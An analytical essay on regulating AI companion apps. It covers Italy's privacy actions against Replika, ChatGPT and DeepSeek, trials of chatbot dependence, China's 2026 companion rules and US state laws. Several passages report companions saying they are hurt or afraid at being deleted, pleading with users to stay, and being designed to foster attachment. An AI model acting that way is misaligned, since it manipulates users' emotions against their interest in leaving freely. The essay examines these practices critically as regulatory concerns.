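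The Garante is to examine in a new inquiry whether Luka had valid legal grounds for using data at every stage, from training the model to running the app. As the Garante described it, that inquiry does not cover users' dependence on the app. Privacy law has no rule against making a product hard to leave, whereas China's 2026 rules for AI companions address emotional dependence directly.

### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the question of origin

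The Garante has also acted against ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot.

| | Replika | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of the company | United States | United States | China |
| Date of the order | 2 February 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 30 January 2025 |
| Type of limit | Temporary | Temporary | "Definitive" |
| Risk to minors cited | Yes | Yes | No |
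| What happened to the limit | Suspended on conditions, June 2023 | Suspended on conditions, April 2023 | Still in force in March 2026 |
| Fine | 5 million euros | 15 million euros, annulled in March 2026 | None in the order |

The Garante made similar complaints against two American products, Replika and ChatGPT. OpenAI said ChatGPT was for people aged 13 and over but did not check ages, and the Garante again warned that children could receive answers unsuited to their development (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). It also objected to inaccurate answers about people. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, according to IRIS Merlin. The Garante gave it until 30 April to meet a list of conditions (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023), and the service returned at the end of that month.

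The Garante treated DeepSeek more severely than Replika. It sent questions to the two companies behind DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and that the GDPR did not apply to them, although registered users in Italy could still log in through the website. The following day the Garante limited their processing of Italian users' data and set no conditions for lifting the limit. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cited the companies' failure to cooperate, an inadequate privacy notice, the lack of an EU representative and the storage of data in China. It did not mention children, mood or health.

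The companies' conduct explains most of the difference. Luka and OpenAI negotiated with the Garante, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it. But one of the Garante's reasons for acting against DeepSeek did depend on location. It held that storing data in China breached the GDPR's security rule, without describing any weakness in the storage. Luka kept its users' data on Amazon servers in the United States, and the Garante's only complaint about this was that the privacy notice was confusing about transfers. The Garante may have had good reasons to distrust Chinese storage more, since Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data, but it did not state them.

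There is little sign that the Garante was protecting Italian companies. In 2025 it also suspended a face recognition system at Milan's Linate airport that stored the data of more than 24,500 passengers, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). It stopped a company based in the British Virgin Islands from processing Italians' data through Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude pictures. The Garante only warned the start-up behind the closest Italian product to Replika on its list, a tool that reads workers' chats to estimate their stress. However, workers chose whether to use the tool, so the milder treatment is not clear evidence of favouritism. Testing for favouritism properly would require an Italian companion app with the same faults as Replika.

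The GDPR itself puts foreign companies at a more systematic disadvantage. A company with an office in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that office is, while a company without one can face every national regulator separately. OpenAI used this rule to overturn its fine. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, but the judge found no legal basis for treating those breaches differently. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026).

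Luka had similarly argued that it had staff in the Netherlands who made decisions about data. The Garante rejected this because Luka did not name a Dutch company or supply any documents. If Luka had set up a genuine EU office before April 2025, it could probably have moved the case out of Italy too.

Defenders of the Garante can point to how quickly companies responded. Within weeks of the ChatGPT order, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The commentary also questioned the size of OpenAI's fine, which was not far below the 20 million euros imposed on Clearview AI, criticised for mass surveillance with face recognition. Stanzione said in July 2025, when discussing teenagers' relationships with AI, that strict age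 checks remain essential but that schools and other institutions should also teach children about the risks (Ferri, 2025, *Sempre più adolescenti puntano ai rapporti parasociali con l'IA*).

### Does companion use cause dependence?

The Garante had almost no research on dependence to draw on in 2023. Researchers have since run several randomised trials.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants typed or spoke, and they discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The version made little difference to their loneliness or dependence. But in every version, those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the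 amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonely may use a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

Other trials have compared chatbots with different activities. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos, and that the relief recurred daily over a week. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned about 300 new university students to spend two weeks exchanging messages with another student, chatting with a supportive bot or keeping a short journal. Texting with another student reduced loneliness, but the bot did no better than the journal, which suggests that feeling better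 straight after a chat does not necessarily make someone less lonely in general.

The trial most relevant to Replika varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied 3,532 people, some for a month. Over time, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots less but showed more signs of attachment to them, and a month of emotional conversations brought no clear improvement in their mental health. Wanting something more while liking it less is a familiar pattern in addiction research. Because the researchers controlled the chatbots' behaviour, this is the best evidence that design can create attachment, although attachment falls well short of addiction. All these trials studied adults, which matters for regulators concerned mainly with children.

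Observational studies cover far more people in everyday conditions, but they cannot identify causes. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with a companion from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities about chatbots. It sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher, and compared the harms that users described with six signs of behavioural addiction. Among people with an AI romantic partner, the most common sign was using it to change their mood (38 per cent), and 15 per cent of cases involved strong attachment. Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25 per cent) and guardians (19 per cent).

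If this pattern is real, a regulator that concentrates on romance and sex could miss the companions that interfere most with people's lives. But people may look for a coach because their lives are already in disorder. The percentages are also not rates of addiction, because the researchers inferred the signs from posts without diagnosing anyone, and someone who feels better after a chat shows the first sign without having a problem. People who post about their companion are unlikely to be typical users, and 62 per cent of the posts came from the Replika community. The researchers took only posts with a popularity score above 25 from the Character.AI community, which may favour dramatic stories.

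A more representative Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though here too the loneliness may have preceded the AI use. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

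On this evidence, a regulator could justify precautionary limits on chatbots that press users for a relationship, especially when those users are children. The evidence does not yet support the claim that companion chatbots in general make people ill.

### The harm of taking a companion away

Restricting a companion app can itself hurt users who are attached to their companions. In early February 2023, as the Italian order took effect, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika for users everywhere. The Garante had not asked for this, and its order applied only to Italy, so it is unclear whether the order prompted the change. Users wrote that their companions had turned cold or become someone else, and the moderators of Replika's Reddit community posted links to suicide prevention services. By the end of March, Luka had restored sexual conversations for users who had been active on 1 February,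 but not for new users.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared what users posted before and after the update and ran experiments to test their explanation for users' reactions. Users who felt the companion was no longer the same individual were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. In further studies, users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and would mourn it more than other products. Users may exaggerate when they describe their feelings after an upsetting event, and those who post are probably the most attached. Still, the experiments support the explanation that users grieved over a perceived change in the companion's identity as well as the loss of a feature.

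Italian users lost the whole app, not just one feature. Neither the Garante nor Luka is known to have asked them how they coped. Some may have used a VPN, as many Italians did when ChatGPT was unavailable, but the most distressed users were not necessarily the most able to do so.

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list vulnerability to being discontinued and the lack of a natural end to the relationship among the traits they hypothesise could be harmful. Replika users have described guilt at deleting or neglecting their companions, and some companions reportedly say they are hurt or afraid at the prospect. A regulator could reasonably forbid that response, since it makes leaving harder without benefiting the user.

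The Garante could also have separated children from adults sooner. It could have stopped new registrations at once, closed the accounts of users who had said they were minors and given everyone else a few weeks to prove their age. Even short notice would have let adults say goodbye and save their conversations, which they have a right to under the GDPR. When a company has to change a companion's character, a regulator could require a warning and a gradual transition, because much of the harm seems to come from users' sense that the companion's identity has abruptly changed. Knox and colleagues mention a gentler ending from the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets that died when children neglected them, could instead grow up, find a partner and leave. A similar ending might spare some users grief, although nobody has tested it on AI companions and some adults would find it patronising.

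Delaying the February 2023 order by a few weeks would have given children unchecked access to Replika for longer, while Luka continued to process data without a clear legal ground. Users' grief also gives a company a bargaining advantage, because enforcing the law against it seems crueller when its customers are more dependent. This is a good argument for acting early. Luka told the Garante that Italians made up only a minimal proportion of its users, so the order probably separated fewer people from their companions in 2023 than the same order would have a few years later.

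## China's 2026 rules for AI companions

China now has the law on emotional dependence that Italy's regulator lacked when it acted against Replika. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), which took effect on 15 July. Companies may not make addiction a goal of their service, must let users end a conversation at once, and may not offer children a virtual partner or parent. The rules also forbid companions to promote "historical nihilism", the Chinese Communist Party's term for accounts of its past that it rejects. They do not mention a company's nationality, but an earlier registration system had already kept most foreign chatbots off the Chinese market.

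### Where the worry came from

Chinese officials took their examples largely from abroad. Li Qiangzhi, of a government research institute, cited the American lawsuits against the companion app Character.AI over teenage suicides and the Italian action against Replika, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Singer and Sheehan (2026) note in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that no comparable case had become well known in China.

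The domestic evidence was a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 schoolchildren by the China Youth and Children Research Center. People's Daily's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) reports that nearly half turned to AI when something troubled them. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that more than 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. That figure is alarming, but the survey cannot show whether chatbots made children withdraw or attracted children who were already withdrawn. It also covered no adults, although most of the duties protect users of every age.

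The internet regulator, the state planning commission, the industry and police ministries, and the market regulator issued the Measures. None of the five is a health authority. A State Council plan calls for faster development of companion AI, and the Measures encourage its use in looking after children and keeping older people company.

### Which services count

The Measures cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide "sustained emotional interaction" to the public in China. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless these involve such interaction.

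The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 did not include the word "sustained" or the exclusions, so it could have covered nearly every chatbot. The final wording is narrower but still does not define emotional interaction. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft China's technical standards, proposed a test that a system would meet if it did any two of three things: recognise the user's emotions, let that recognition affect its answers, and reply in a structured empathetic style. Under this test, an AI maths tutor that noticed a pupil's frustration and answered more gently would count as a companion, at least for that exchange. An official standard could draw the line more sensibly, but companies had to decide which features to keep before the rules took effect.

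### What changed between the draft and the final text

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours of continuous use | Pop-up telling the user to pause | Reminder every two hours to watch the time |
| User threatens suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation and the company alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The company provides help and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
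| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners; under-14s need consent for other companion services |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or others close to them | Guidance, risk warnings and help |
| Using chats to train models | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

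The rules kept the two-hour reminder in a weaker form. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as applying only to users who show signs of dependence, but the text of the rules applies it to anyone who keeps using the service for two hours. The change probably matters little, because neither version stops the conversation and TikTok's similar reminder barely reduced teenagers' use.

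Dropping the human takeover was arguably an improvement. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had pointed out that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The remaining duty to alert someone also carries a risk, because the parent the company calls may be the source of a teenager's distress.

The change for older users is harder to defend on health grounds. A chatbot that speaks as a widow's late husband may comfort her, deepen her isolation or help somebody defraud her, and the final text leaves the company to handle all three with warnings and advice. Older people are a large potential market as well as a group at risk, since China has 323 million people aged 60 or over and more than half of older people live without their children.

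The rule on training data mattered most to the companies. Chinese developers normally use conversations to improve their models unless the user opts out, and Singer and Sheehan had expected the government to soften the draft's demand for consent. Users often tell companions about their health problems and sex lives, which count as sensitive information, so the remaining protection for sensitive data could be substantial if companies classify it honestly.

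The final text became much stricter only on minors. A parent can consent to a 12-year-old talking to a virtual friend, but not to a 17-year-old having a virtual girlfriend.

### Health duties and political duties

Most of the health duties concern how the product behaves. Article 8 forbids companies from flattering users excessively, creating emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. Read literally, the article requires officials to prove all three, which would be difficult. The trials of relationship-seeking chatbots found that design can increase attachment, but they did not find that it ruins friendships.

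Under Article 19, a service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. A companion that pleads with its user to stay breaks this rule, and an inspector can check for that in a few minutes. The Measures also require pop-up warnings for users who seem dependent, and a version for minors that lets parents see a summary of their child's use, block characters and limit spending.

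Article 8 also contains the political duties, which bar a companion from generating content that incites subversion, calls for the overthrow of the socialist system, supports illegal religious activities, spreads rumours or violates "core socialist values". The draft had a shorter list that did not mention subversion or historical nihilism. Between December and April, the government weakened several of the health duties and spelled out the political ones in more detail.

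Safety assessments enforce both sets of duties. Before launching a companion service or adding such a feature, a company must assess the safety of the service and send a report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. It must do this again when new technology substantially changes the service, when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month, or when the service might threaten national security. The report covers training data, which must conform to core socialist values, and also crisis handling, users' ages, the time they spend on the service, complaints, and the protection of minors and older people. Provincial officials review the reports every year and can inspect the company.

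Companies carry out the assessment themselves and the Measures do not require them to wait for approval, so it is not formally a licence. But app stores must check for the assessment and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules, so a company without one cannot easily reach the public. Separate ethics rules from the same spring require expert review of some AI projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. Users may never learn whether a companion app was removed for encouraging self-harm or for discussing the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

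The assessment has no category for dependence and covers it only indirectly, through figures such as time spent, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*.

The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 US dollars) that applies only when a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused actual harm. Italy fined Luka far more for privacy breaches alone. Chinese companies have more to fear from regulators' power to suspend new registrations or order them to stop the service.

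### Why the rules meet few foreign products

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have also had to follow the rules translated in Sidley's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). A chatbot that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and registration with the Cyberspace Administration. Its answers must uphold core socialist values, and a technical standard sets out how to test them. The rules expressly cover foreign providers, and the regulator can have internet companies act against foreign services that do not comply.

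OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. This is partly by choice, since OpenAI and Anthropic leave China off their lists of supported countries, but a company that wanted to enter would first have to build a censored product.

The companion rules mainly burden Chinese companies, so they are a poor example of protectionism. The trade barrier is the registration system, which shelters a domestic AI companion market that industry estimates put at 50 billion yuan (about 7.4 billion dollars) in 2025. The companion rules do contain some industrial policy, as Article 6 promises state support for independent innovation in algorithms, software frameworks and chips.

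Lawyers disagree about whether the companion rules apply to foreign companies that serve Chinese users from abroad. In a January 2026 commentary on the draft, Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of the law firm Han Kun thought its wording could cover such companies. Latham & Watkins considers this unlikely under the final text, which, unlike the 2023 rules, does not mention foreign providers. The question matters little in practice while the 2023 rules keep such companies out.

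### Companion apps for export

The Measures protect "the public" within China, so they do not cover services that Chinese companies offer only to users abroad. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, runs the companion app Xingye for Chinese users and Talkie for users elsewhere. The Measures prohibit it from offering a virtual boyfriend to a 15-year-old in Shanghai but not to one in Manila.

The exemption for apps used abroad resembles the complaint that China keeps a healthier TikTok for itself, though here the difference is written into law. But most countries regulate consumer products this way, protecting their own residents and leaving exports to the importing country. The exemption also benefits adults abroad in one respect, because the political content rules do not apply outside China.

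The Chinese company has already had to build the safeguards for its home market. A regulator in Australia or California could therefore ask why the company's foreign version lacks the minors' mode, the parental controls and the immediate exit, and it could hardly reply that they are technically impossible. Without such a demand, the company has a commercial reason to leave them out, since they are meant to make people spend less time with the product.

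### Closures, migration and grief

The largest companies responded by removing companions altogether. Tencent took them out of its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. In early July ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down user-created characters in Doubao and Qwen, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*. In March Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen 166 million, though only some had a companion.

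The Measures did not require this, since adults may still have virtual partners. The companies probably wanted to keep their general assistants out of the new category, so that hundreds of millions of people would not have to register under its rules for ordinary tasks such as getting help with a spreadsheet. If so, the category's vague definition caused much of the disruption.

Users had about ten days' notice. Article 20 requires notice where possible but sets no minimum period. Some people lost characters modelled on dead relatives, or AI lovers they had talked to every day for two years. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) described how Li Linlin cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Some parents of small children were relieved.

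*China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some users suspected the government wanted to raise the birth rate. The text of the rules gives this theory little support, because it bans virtual partners only for minors, and a policy aimed at births would have started with single adults.

Many companions moved to other apps instead of disappearing. ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to transfer their data to Maoxiang, its character-chat app, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Other companion apps also reported an influx of users. This substitution is awkward because people who had used a companion inside a general assistant moved to apps that offer only companions. ByteDance kept many of its customers, who may now be using a more engaging product.

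Age checks varied between apps. By August, apps including EVE and MoMood required adults to enter a name, an identity card number and an emergency contact, and some apps shut minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. But Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" verify age, and a user could enter minor mode by admitting to being under age. That mode offered four characters: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper, so children had little reason to admit their age. Children can also register with an adult's identity, as they do to get round the gaming limits.

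Earlier cases suggest that officials will act more readily against sexual content than against unhealthy attachment, which is much harder for an inspector to recognise. MiniMax's first companion app, Glow, left several app stores in 2023 because of pornographic content, and in June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of Zhumengdao over suggestive chats that harmed minors. The companies' reports will include figures on time spent, which could show whether people become less absorbed in their companions, but the Measures do not require anyone to publish these figures.

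### The American state laws

American states have concentrated on particular dangers of companion chatbots. California's law, SB 243, requires the bots to disclose that they are AI when a reasonable person might be misled, follow a procedure for conversations about suicide, and remind users known to be minors every three hours to take a break. It also requires measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors. New York requires similar disclosure and a procedure for detecting suicidal users. Laws in Oregon and Washington, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, go further for minors by restricting reward loops and messages in which a bot acts abandoned. California lets injured users sue, so a company can choose its own precautions but may have to pay if they fail. China prescribes the precautions and checks for them before launch. Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, but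 advance checks can lead a cautious company to close a harmless service.

### Can other countries copy the dependence rules?

Just Security argues that the United States should learn from China's approach without copying all of it. American laws mostly address what a chatbot says or who it is talking to. But a companion can harm an adult without mentioning suicide, if its makers have designed it to become the person's only confidant. China treats dependence on a companion as a risk in itself, at any age. Just Security recommends federal rules that do the same, with product design requirements and a regulator able to enforce them.

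Critics can reply that the dependence rules only work as part of a system of surveillance and censorship. To detect dependence or despair, a company has to analyse intimate conversations. The Measures also require it to register users, keep logs and cooperate with inspections, in which the police ministry has a role. A user who tells a companion about losing faith in the government therefore creates a record linked to a real identity. The vague ban on "excessively catering" to users also gives officials a reason to act against any popular service they dislike.

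Some Chinese scholars also see the values as part of the design. In a 2026 comparison of the Chinese draft with American laws, Xin Yanyan of Fudan University writes that the American approach defends individual choice through procedure, while the Chinese one builds social values into AI. Xin means this as praise, but it supports the critics' point. If the state defines a healthy relationship, its judgement about emotional dependence is also a judgement about how people should live.

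The objection is much stronger against some duties than others. A company can honour a request to leave without storing the conversation, and a legislature can forbid bots to plead with users without taking a position on socialism. Time-based reminders need only a timer. But detecting emotional dependence requires reading what people write, and a country that copies that duty should at least limit what the company may keep and whom it may tell. This problem is not unique to China, since California's suicide procedure also involves some monitoring.

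A broad ban on creating dependence would also be hard to defend in American courts, because a chatbot's affectionate replies may count as protected speech. A narrow rule on exit would be easier to defend, but it might not reduce dependence, since the users most attached to a companion may not want to leave.

There is also a case for tolerating some attachment. A therapist interviewed in TechRadar's *'No wonder people are turning to it'* warned that banning companions could worsen loneliness, because people can find it meaningful to be heard, even by a machine. This argument applies more to the abrupt closures than to the Measures, which let adults keep their companions.

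Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue in a 2026 article in Sun Yat-sen University's journal that the Measures identify vulnerable people too crudely and should take account of users' mental condition. A depressed 30-year-old with no friends may be at more risk than a sociable 70-year-old, yet only the older user gets special protection. But a company can't give depressed users extra protection without identifying them, and in China it would be adding information about their mental health to a file that already contains their names.
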